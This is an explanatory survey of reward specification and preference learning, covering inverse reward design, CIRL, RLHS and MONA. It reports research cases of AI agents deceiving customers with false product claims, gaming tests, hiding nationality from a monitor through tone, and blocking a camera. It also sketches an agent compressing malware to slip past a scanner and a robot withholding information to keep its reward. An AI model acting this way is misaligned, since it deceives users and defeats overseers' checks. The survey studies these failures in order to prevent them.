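Some researchers argue that an agent acting in the real world has to learn its utility function. Suppose a designer wants an agent to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. If the utility function counts paperclips in the agent's camera images, a paperclip stops counting when the agent looks away, so the agent has a reason to keep looking at the paperclips it has instead of making more. If the function counts them in the agent's internal model of the world, the designer has to know in advance how the agent will represent paperclips, and this representation may change as the agent learns. Chess avoids both problems because its rules fix the pieces and the goal. These researchers conclude that in an open world, the designer has to supply examples of good and bad situations and let the agent generalise.

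This is an argument from difficulty, not a proof. Its proponents are fairly hopeful about the consequences, because neural networks are good at learning vague human concepts, a designer can correct a learnt function with more examples, and an agent that pushed its function far beyond those examples might behave erratically, which would limit what it could achieve.

Critics accept that the function must be learnt but dispute the last point. An agent that maximises a badly wrong utility function can still act coherently. For instance, if the learnt function assigns high utility to certain camera images, the agent has a stable goal and can plan for it. Planning also makes errors in the function more harmful, just as a longer search was more likely to find the fault in the automatic marker. A learnt utility function is therefore still a proxy objective, and it helps if the agent tracks its uncertainty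 about the true one.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent treat the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what she wants. She chose it with certain situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what she wants in those situations but may be worthless in others.

Let M be the environment in which she tested the agent, w̃ the reward she wrote and w a candidate for her true reward. The method assumes that she is more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in M:

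P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward in M of an agent that pursues w̃).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good she is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate:

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M) × P(w),

where P(w) is its probability before the agent saw what she wrote.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that has to cross dirt and grass to reach a target, and later encounters lava, which its designer had not thought of. Suppose the penalty per square is 1 for dirt, either 1 or 3 for grass, and either 1 or 10 for lava, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to all four combinations. The training map has no lava, and the robot can reach the target over 6 squares of dirt or take a shortcut over 4 squares of grass. The designer sets the penalties to 1 for dirt, 3 for grass and, without thinking about it, 1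 for lava.

With this reward the robot takes the dirt route, which has a true value of −6. If grass really costs 3, the short cut is worth −12, and writing 3 was a good choice. If grass costs 1, the short cut is worth −4, and writing 3 was a mistake. With β = 1, the probability that she would write 3 for grass is

e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²) ≈ 0.998 if grass costs 3, and

e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.119 if grass costs 1.

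The robot now assigns an 89% probability to the penalty for grass being 3. It still assigns equal probability to the two possible penalties for lava, because the map had no lava, so no penalty she wrote for it could have changed the robot's path.

On a new map, the robot can cross 3 squares of dirt and 1 of lava, or go round over 10 squares of dirt.

| | Across the lava | Round it |
|---|---|---|
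| If lava costs 1 | −4 | −10 |
| If lava costs 10 | −13 | −10 |
| Average | −8.5 | −10 |
| Worst case | −13 | −10 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the lava. A robot that maximises expected reward does too, because averaging over the candidate rewards is the same as planning with a single reward in which lava carries a penalty of 5.5. Uncertainty alone does not make the robot cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make it cautious by adding a second step, in which the robot picks the path whose lowest possible reward across the candidates is highest, and this path goes round the lava.

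Because the second step assumes the worst about everything unfamiliar, the robot will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Its choice can also depend on where each candidate reward has its zero. If we subtract 10 from both routes in the row where lava costs 1, the lava route still scores 6 points higher in that row. But the worst cases become −14 across the lava and −20 round it, so the robot crosses. The designer therefore has to choose a reference point. In a preliminary comparison of three, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring every candidate against the robot's typical path in training.

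In the main experiments, training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, which one registered as the target and the other as grass. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 numerical readings per square and had no separate indicator for lava. It still mostly avoided the lava when the designer's reward depended directly on the readings. Every method did much worse when the reward depended on a program's classification of each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program sometimes misclassified lava as the target.

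These maps are tiny, and the designers in the experiments were simulated. The method also needs a candidate reward close to the true one, and it has to solve a planning problem for each of many possible rewards to predict how the robot would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow only rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes this restriction and requires only that the agent can assign initial probabilities to the candidates and approximately update them.

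### A game with one shared reward

The robot could ask what the lava penalty is instead of guessing. On the new map, if it learns that the penalty is 1, it crosses the lava and scores −4. If it learns that the penalty is 10, it goes around and scores −10. The average is −7, compared with −8.5 without asking, so asking is worth up to 1.5 points.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a setting in which questions and teaching arise naturally. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual method for inferring a reward from behaviour, looks for a reward under which a person's observed actions would be optimal or nearly so. In the cooperative version, a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Only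 the human knows θ. The robot tries to maximise her reward without adopting her desires as its own, so if she wants coffee, it should bring her coffee rather than want coffee itself.

Their main example shows why the human might teach the robot. She values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint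 plan, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

Acting like an expert is not always the best way to teach a robot, even if the robot assumes that it is watching one. In a simulated navigation task with 500 different rewards, robots learnt more from demonstrations chosen to be instructive than from expert ones. An expert went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, whereas an instructive demonstrator also visited other good places.

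Finding the best joint plan is easier than in most games with hidden information, because only θ is hidden. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the problem reduces to planning for one agent that observes only part of the state, and that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ. Such planning is still PSPACE-complete over a fixed number of steps. The plan also assumes that the two players can coordinate perfectly in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede real people and robots cannot do.

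Once the robot has to act alone, its best strategy in this game is to maximise the average of the rewards it considers possible. In the lava example, that means crossing the lava. Safety in this model therefore comes mainly from further communication, which only covers what one of the players thinks to communicate.

### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function with a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world, and would align the agent's incentives with the employer's aims. Lawyers and economists have long held that such contracts are usually impossible to write. The parties can't think of everything, drafting takes time and effort, and courts can't verify some events. The parties may also leave gaps on purpose, planning to renegotiate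 when they know more.

Each of these reasons has a counterpart in reward design, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They recommend looking for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract. For example, a designer may have to choose between releasing a system now and waiting until she knows enough to write a better reward.

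People manage with incomplete contracts partly because law and custom fill the gaps. If a farmer promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200, both sides may understand, without writing it down, that he need not deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop and that the buyer need not pay for rotten peas. A robot with a written reward has no such background unless someone builds it in or the robot learns it. A robot that understood gardeners' customs, for example, would not need a separate clause about every flower bed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on how to give robots this background.

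The comparison between employees and robots is limited because an employee has his own wishes and needs a reason to cooperate, whereas a designer chooses what a robot will pursue. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that this difference shrinks once the robot is running. If its reward differs from what people want, the robot and the people may work against each other, and a capable robot might withhold information to stop anyone from rewriting its reward. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning avoids this conflict in theory, because the robot never has a reward of its own to protect.

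### Separating aims from limits

To infer what someone wants from her choices, an agent needs an assumption about how well she chooses. Suppose a chess player loses her queen to a trap four moves deep. Two explanations predict her move. She may want to win but see only three moves ahead, or she may see the trap and want to lose the queen.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observing a person's behaviour can determine what she wants without further assumptions. They model the person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and so captures all her skill, biases and blind spots. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if p(R) equals her actual policy π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair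 fit, because a planner can ignore its input and always produce π.

The usual answer to a problem like this is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and show that three absurd explanations are about as short as any:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces π regardless.
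- She wants, at every moment, exactly what she does, and her planner picks whatever has the highest immediate reward.
- She wants, at every moment, to avoid what she does, and her planner picks whatever has the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits π must contain enough information to reproduce it. Given π, each of these three explanations takes only a few more lines of code, so no other explanation that fits can be much shorter than they are.

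If a player wants to win and plans well but imperfectly, her moves are equally consistent with wanting to lose and planning badly to the same degree. An agent that inferred the second explanation would help her lose. Simplicity hardly favours either explanation, because the second only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to include details of human bias, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and for wine. They call this a conjecture and support it informally, by pointing out that people disagree about which choices are rational and that nobody has found a simple rule for deciding. The argument about the twin does not rely on this conjecture. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove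 the absurd explanations.

Asking a person what she wants doesn't escape the theorem, because her answers are also behaviour and a planner could produce false ones. Examining how she makes decisions might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and think the odds favour her. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is better. A programmer who could read Alice's decision procedure might see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner, but he would still have to know what its variables stand for.

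People judge each other's aims every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these assumptions normative because a learner cannot get them from observation alone. Under the theorem, a learner can still infer what people want, as long as someone gives it assumptions of this kind.

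Even correct assumptions can lead to an unwelcome result. If a person plans badly and gets a reward of 6 when she could get 10, a robot designed to maximise her reward can increase it by taking her decisions away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model does not account for self-determination. The robot would leave her in charge only if its estimate of her reward included the value she places on deciding for herself.

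### Modelling the mistakes

A learner that overestimates a person's skill can become confident of something false. In the fishery example, a manager either catches 10 tonnes a year forever or takes all 50 at once. Suppose she cares about every future catch but looks only one year ahead, so she empties the stock. The learner assumes that she has perfect foresight, apart from choosing the wrong option at random 5% of the time. It considers two discount factors: 0.9, at which a manager with perfect foresight would fish sustainably, and 0.7, at which she would empty the stock. Each time the manager empties a stock, the odds in favour of 0.7 rise by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19. After three fisheries they have risen by a factor of 6,859, and more data of this kind makes the learner still more confident in the wrong discount factor. An agent that then managed a fishery on her behalf, with perfect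 foresight and a discount factor of 0.7, would empty it too.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, include such limits in their model of the person. Their agents may have false beliefs and may discount hyperbolically, which means dividing a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the agent prefers $100 now. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23, so the agent plans to wait the extra day for the $110. When day 30 comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

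The main example from Evans and colleagues involves a vegetarian café and a doughnut shop. Suppose the café is worth 12, the doughnuts are worth 6, and the discount rate k is 1. Alice starts 7 steps from the café, on a route that passes the doughnut shop after 5. The café counts as 12/8 = 1.5 and the doughnuts as 6/6 = 1, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnuts count as 6 and the café, 2 steps further on, as 12/3 = 4, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she did not predict this. Beth has the same preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a 9-step detour around the shop. By that route the café counts as 12/10 = 1.2, which is still more than the doughnuts' 1.

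A learner that allows only for random slips would infer from Alice's lunch that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program instead calculates how probable her observed path is under many combinations of preferences, beliefs, strength of discounting, foresight about temptation and random error. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the most likely combinations.

They compared the program's conclusions with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of the two walks after seeing evidence that the walker liked the café. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice's walk and avoiding it for Beth's. In the second, people who had not seen this evidence wrote their own explanations, and their three most plausible explanations for each walk matched the program's. Both gave more weight to false beliefs, such as not knowing that a nearer doughnut shop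 was open, than to temptation. In the third, the walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people thought she did, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is weak support, since an even split is within that margin.

The experiments show that the program's inferences about a very simple situation roughly match people's. They can't show that it is right about what anyone wants, because the walkers were invented and the only standard was other people's judgement. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority. Their list of possible limits is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. It rules out someone who loves being tempted and hates cafés, and a limit missing from the list can still mislead the program, as the short horizon misled the learner at the fishery.

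*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that people's preferences are easier to identify when their decisions are more uncertain. It studies yes-or-no decisions, where the learner wants to know how people weigh one kind of mistake against the other. Suppose a doctor thinks that missing a disease is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient. She should then treat anyone whose chance of having the disease is above 10%. If her tests always gave a definite answer, she would treat exactly the sick patients, as would a doctor with any other trade-off, so her decisions wouldn't reveal hers. Her decisions about patients whose chances are near 10% do reveal it. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, a learner can recover such preferences exactly even from someone who decides imperfectly. These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann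 because the learner starts with assumptions about what form the preferences take and how they affect decisions.

### Values in someone else's picture of the world

Even a perfect account of a person's mistakes would not establish what her values are about. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. She would much prefer a world without it, but she probably won't notice it in the pictures, so she ranks the two worlds about equally.

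She cares what happens to those people, whether or not she finds out. In her mind, their fate is a latent variable, something she believes exists but doesn't observe directly. An AI that learns only from her rankings learns to satisfy her estimates of how well things are going. *the pointers problem distilled* describes the result as an AI for which suffering is acceptable as long as nobody can see it. Such an AI will hide a harm if preventing it would cost five times as much.

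Working out what is really happening may not be enough for an AI to apply a person's values, because those values use the concepts in her own model of the world, and the AI's model may not contain them. Suppose a patient in 1700 asks her physician to restore the balance of her humours, the four fluids that physicians then blamed for most illnesses. A machine with modern medical knowledge would find nothing in her body to balance. It could aim for her health, for the feeling of being well, or for whatever she would ask for after studying medicine. These aims may require different treatments, and her request doesn't determine which aim she meant.

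A more accurate model of the world can therefore make an AI better at predicting events without making it better at knowing which of them matter to her. Attaching utilities to propositions instead of complete worlds, as Demski suggests, at least lets her values be stated in her own concepts, but someone still has to translate those concepts into the terms of the AI's model. Many concepts will cause little trouble, because an AI trained on what people write probably has something in its model that corresponds closely to pain or to a broken promise. The designer still has to find it and define the AI's goal in terms of it, when the only evidence she can give the AI is pain she knows about and promises she knows were broken.

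de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, raises a related difficulty, which he calls the value generalization problem. People care about far more than they can ever show by their actions. Few people will ever have to choose between two languages that are dying out, for example, but many would mind if both disappeared. A learner has to predict such values from a limited sample of choices about other things. Showing people the results of an action before they judge it gives the learner better evidence about whatever those results reveal, but none about a harm that never comes to light.

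## Judging actions by foresight, hindsight or approval

An evaluator who scores an action before its results arrive has to predict them, and an agent can learn to take actions whose results the evaluator overestimates. The evaluator can instead wait for the results or look at a simulation of them. Another approach is to reward each action for how sensible it looks to an overseer, regardless of its results.

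### Ratings that come too early

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of conversations, and the developers fit a reward model to their choices. They usually assume that

P(someone prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β × [R(A) − R(B)])),

where R is the total reward of a conversation and β measures how reliably people pick the better one. With β = 1, for example, a conversation worth 2 more than its rival wins 88% of the time. The developers then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model.

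People usually make these choices as soon as a conversation ends. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that the value of advice often depends on what happens when someone acts on it. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. A suitable television at the best price is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If the shop's chatbot tells her the truth, she buys nothing and ends up with 0. If it claims that one set has 8K resolution, and she is 90% sure this is true, she expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. She leaves a good rating, but ends up with −1 because the television is unsuitable.

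The 0.8 is the conversation's foresight value and the −1 is its hindsight value. Liang and colleagues define both as expected values of the same utility U, which is the discounted sum of the customer's rewards after the conversation:

foresight value = E[U | the customer's beliefs after the conversation]

hindsight value = E[U | the beliefs of a world model],

where a world model is a program that predicts what happens next. The chatbot can raise the foresight value just by changing what the customer believes. If the developers keep the conversation out of the world model's input, the chatbot can affect the hindsight value only through what she goes on to do.

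To test this, Liang and colleagues trained small language models to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The adviser saw the price and eight features of each of three options. The customer could not see the features, and saw the prices only in some versions. A larger language model played the customer and supplied the ratings. When these ratings came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. The advisers learned to exaggerate good features and leave out bad ones, and one falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution.

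### Simulated hindsight

The proposed remedy is to simulate the consequences before asking for a rating. The customer decides what to buy, a world model predicts what follows, and the evaluator uses this information to compare conversations. The table shows results for one of the shopping advisers, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
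|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After results simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After results simulated by the adviser's own small model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, harder optimisation did more damage. An adviser trained on a fixed set of comparisons ended with a utility of −0.51, while the one in the table, which kept generating new answers and collecting scores for them, ended with −0.71.

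Liang and colleagues then tested two advisers with 200 people, who chose products to meet a given requirement. They rated the adviser, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the adviser again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers used the rate of returns as the regret rate.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
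| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first ratings could not have told the two advisers apart. The purchases were imaginary, but people gave the ratings, not another language model. Training on simulated hindsight also modestly improved accuracy outside the shopping task. On a set of tests for false statements, average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on simulated hindsight.

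Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings approach the ideal as evaluators see further ahead. If an evaluator sees N steps of results, and each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max, the later steps can change the difference between two conversations by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

This limit shrinks towards zero as N grows. The formula accounts only for results that come too late for the evaluator to see, not for errors in the results the evaluator does see.

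Such errors come from the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that an adviser has no reason to distort the simulation, because the simulator does not take the adviser's answers as input. But an adviser can still benefit from a mistake the simulator makes every time. Suppose a cheap laptop breaks after a year, but the simulator always predicts it will last five. Evaluators will then see satisfied customers whenever the adviser recommends it, and training will favour that recommendation.

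The small simulator did nearly as well as the large one, which suggests that simulated hindsight can tolerate some inaccuracy. However, the task was only to determine whether a product met a stated requirement. A simulator also cannot show evaluators a kind of harm missing from its model of the world, as damage to the ozone layer would have been in 1930.

### Waiting for the real results

Real events avoid the simulator's errors. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues train a language model to forecast events such as elections and court decisions. The model reads only news published before a cut-off date and gives a probability p that the event will happen. A second language model reads later news and records the result y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The reward is

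y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecast of 0.9 scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.6 scores −0.51 or −0.92. The rule therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its own estimate of the probability.

The researchers trained the model on events that had already happened, so they did not have to wait for outcomes. The events all came after the period covered by the model's original training data, and the researchers hid the later news from it. After training on 5,120 questions, the model answered 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 every time, to 0.179. A model seven times as large, without this training, scored 0.211. Turtel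 and colleagues work for the company whose platform generated the questions, so an independent replication would carry more weight. They have released the data and the trained model.

The forecaster had little opportunity to hack its reward. The model that recorded the results had no access to the forecasts, and a forecast does not change who wins an election. An agent that runs a shop or a power grid has much more influence over the events that determine its score.

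Delay is another limitation. The events in the training set happened within days or weeks of the forecast. A ministry that closes schools may have to wait 30 years to learn how the closures affected the pupils, and by then schools may have changed so much that the data are of little use for judging them.

Results are also noisy. Suppose one operation succeeds for 70% of patients and another for 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a hospital would need about 350 patients for each operation. If it rewarded surgeons based on the result of each operation, it would often reward the worse choice.

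In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) make a related objection to training language model agents on results alone. Such training gives a lucky guess the same reward as a success the agent had good reason to expect, and it doesn't distinguish expected failures from unexpected ones. In their method, the agent predicts whether it will succeed before it learns the result. If the prediction is wrong, the attempt counts 1 + α times as much in training.

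On a set of science questions, ordinary training left the agent wrong in 34.2% of the cases where it predicted success. With α = 0.5, this fell to 20.9%, and average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 65.7%. Giving extra weight to random attempts raised accuracy almost as much, to 65.4%, but the agent was still wrong in 33.3% of the cases where it predicted success. So the choice of which attempts to weight seems to have improved the agent's predictions of its own success much more than its answers. In longer conversations, which another language model scored, the method with α = 1 raised the average score by 3.9 to 15.3 points, depending on the kind of training it was added to. With α = 2, the error rate among predicted successes fell to 2.5%, but the agent predicted failure nearly every time.

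A wrong prediction does not prove that the agent judged badly. Suppose an action succeeds 90% of the time if some hidden fact is favourable and 10% of the time if it isn't, and both cases are equally likely. Someone who doesn't know the fact can only predict a 50% chance of success, and the variance of the result is 0.25. Learning the fact would remove 0.16 of that variance, and the other 0.09 is chance. Zhang and colleagues use this division to explain why surprises are informative, but their method gives surprises that are pure chance the same extra weight as informative ones. They offer their explanation of why the method improves self-assessment as motivation, not as a guarantee.

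### Approving one step at a time

A hospital can also assess surgeons by whether they chose the right operation given what they knew, whatever happened to the patient. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply this idea to AI agents because they worry about multi-step reward hacking, in which an early step that looks harmless may make cheating possible later.

Because ordinary reinforcement learning counts all later rewards, an early step can earn credit for a reward that arrives much later, including one the agent obtains by cheating. MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to maximise

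rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and rᴬ is an overseer's approval. After each step, the overseer predicts how much it will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. Training then adjusts the agent's behaviour at that step using these two numbers alone. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer approves of each step.

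This can work even if the overseer has not thought of a particular way to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that earns money by sending malicious software, while a scanner checks its outgoing messages. Ordinary training might teach the agent to compress the software so that the scanner misses it, because that leads to more profit later. With MONA, the agent gains nothing by compressing it unless the overseer has some reason to think compression is useful.

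The researchers tested MONA in three small environments, giving MONA agents and ordinarily trained agents the same rewards. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. It received one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that a trivial program would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA agent got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

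In the second environment, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the right decision matched nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and the tone of the summary then guided its decision. A monitor for mentions of nationality almost never found any. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its performance.

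The monitor may not have caused this concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The third environment is a grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 at every step, and the game ends when a camera detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in a second box and score again. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent cheated 0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

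The researchers first gave the overseer in the grid perfect foresight by calculating its approval from the intended behaviour, then added random errors. With large errors, an agent trained one step at a time performed less reliably. Training it to look a few steps ahead restored good performance without bringing back the cheating, which returned only when the agent looked too far ahead. Noisy foresight can therefore be good enough if someone finds a suitable horizon, which is harder when nobody can recognise the cheating.

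### When approval depends on results

Basing approval on what actually follows from a step can undo the benefit of training one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues tried this kind of approval in the loan environment by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and using the quality of its decision as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this helped the fixed copy to choose correctly. Training one step at a time did not prevent this, because the approval itself depended on the later results.

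Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that approval depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer. The most cautious overseer approves a step only if it would help carry out the overseer's own plan. They expect that estimating how useful the step is to the agent will often be better, because judging a plan is easier than making one. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but its traders might notice the hidden signal in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the trick. Approval based on simulated results is riskier still, and approval based on the full real result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

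This puts them at odds with Liang and colleagues. In the shop, feedback based on foresight taught advisers to deceive customers, and feedback based on simulated results largely corrected this. In the loan environment, rewarding results caused cheating that approval based on foresight prevented. The findings differ partly because the evaluators had different information. Customers who could not see the televisions' features had to rely on the adviser, whereas an overseer with the full table would have caught the false claim without any simulation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead its overseer about the current step. They would address this by helping overseers judge better, while still keeping results out of the approval.

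### Good steps that the overseer does not recognise

An overseer who rejects every unfamiliar idea will reject some excellent ones. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, move 37 of the second game looked like a blunder to leading players until they saw how the game developed. Suppose an overseer thinks such a move has a 40% chance of winning and a normal move 55%, when the unusual move's true chance is 70%. A MONA agent will learn the normal move and lose 15 percentage points in its chance of winning. Ordinary training can discover the better move because the winner of a finished game of Go is always clear.

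If the reward has faults, a strategy that the overseer can't understand may be brilliant or may be exploiting one of those faults, and the overseer may not be able to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues accept losing some good strategies to avoid harmful ones. In 2025 they thought that AI systems did not yet pose enough risk to justify this loss. The case for accepting it has been stronger since July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI attacked an outside company.

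The size of a step also matters. The overseer may not see what a single line of a program is for, but if a step is a whole program, the agent may be able to cheat within it, for example by writing code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps as large as the overseer can still judge accurately. Their method removes only the incentive to cheat that training creates, so a model that has acquired a tendency to cheat from another source may still do so.

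Replacing a perfect overseer with a realistic one may make the agent perform worse. Heath trained programs to predict whether an action in the grid was part of intended behaviour or cheating, and used the difference between the two probabilities as approval. The best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed to finish the task. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so its poor performance may be due more to too little training than to poor approval.

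### Feedback as a judgement of regret

People may already approve of actions in roughly the way MONA requires, even when developers treat their feedback as a report on results. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) compares two short clips, one of a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit and one of a car escaping a likely crash with only a scrape. Most reward learning assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If a scrape has a reward of −5, the clips score 0 and −5, so this assumption predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car about to crash.

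Knox and colleagues propose that people judge regret instead, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best available. When chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − [rewards during the clip + V*(end)],

where V* is the value of a situation to someone who acts perfectly from then on. Suppose the first car starts in safety, with a value of 0, and ends where even perfect driving has a value of −50. Its regret is 0 − (0 − 50) = 50. The second car starts where the best possible outcome is a scrape and ends in safety, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0, and people should prefer it.

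When chance matters, an action's regret is the expected value of the best action minus the expected value of the action taken. If a lottery ticket costs £2 and pays £1 on average, buying it has a regret of £1 even if it wins £1,000. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also considers a model based on the change in expected return, which adds the rewards in a clip to the change in value from its start to its end. Under this model, buying the winning ticket scores highly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on their training and how researchers ask the question.

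In a simple grid world, the regret model predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and led to better policies. Knox and colleagues also prove that a learner given unlimited choices made according to regret can recover a reward function with the same best policies as the one behind those choices. This depends on people recognising good behaviour, which an overseer cannot do when faced with AlphaGo's 37th move.

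If people judge by regret, a reward model fitted to their choices may learn the optimal advantage instead of the reward (*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, 2023). The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. It already takes the future into account, so an agent that knew it exactly could act perfectly by choosing the action with the highest advantage at each step.

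*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to text. Someone who reads half of a proof judges it partly by how she expects it to continue, and compares it with what the writer could have done. The paper's training method scores each step in a similar way, taking into account which model wrote the text and how the text was likely to continue. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way won 55.1% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, adjusted for answer length. Direct preference optimisation, a standard method, reached 32.9%. A method that models people's aversion to losses reached 52.3%, but beat the regret method on the Arena-Hard benchmark, 63.9% to 60.1%. The training data came from language models and from checks of mathematical answers, so these results support regret as a training rule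 but don't show that people judge this way.

### Help for overseers and written principles

Other AI systems might help an overseer recognise good steps. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two systems argue for different answers and a person chooses between them. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending it. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories that only the debating models could read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges and found that debate helped when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but results on other tasks were mixed.

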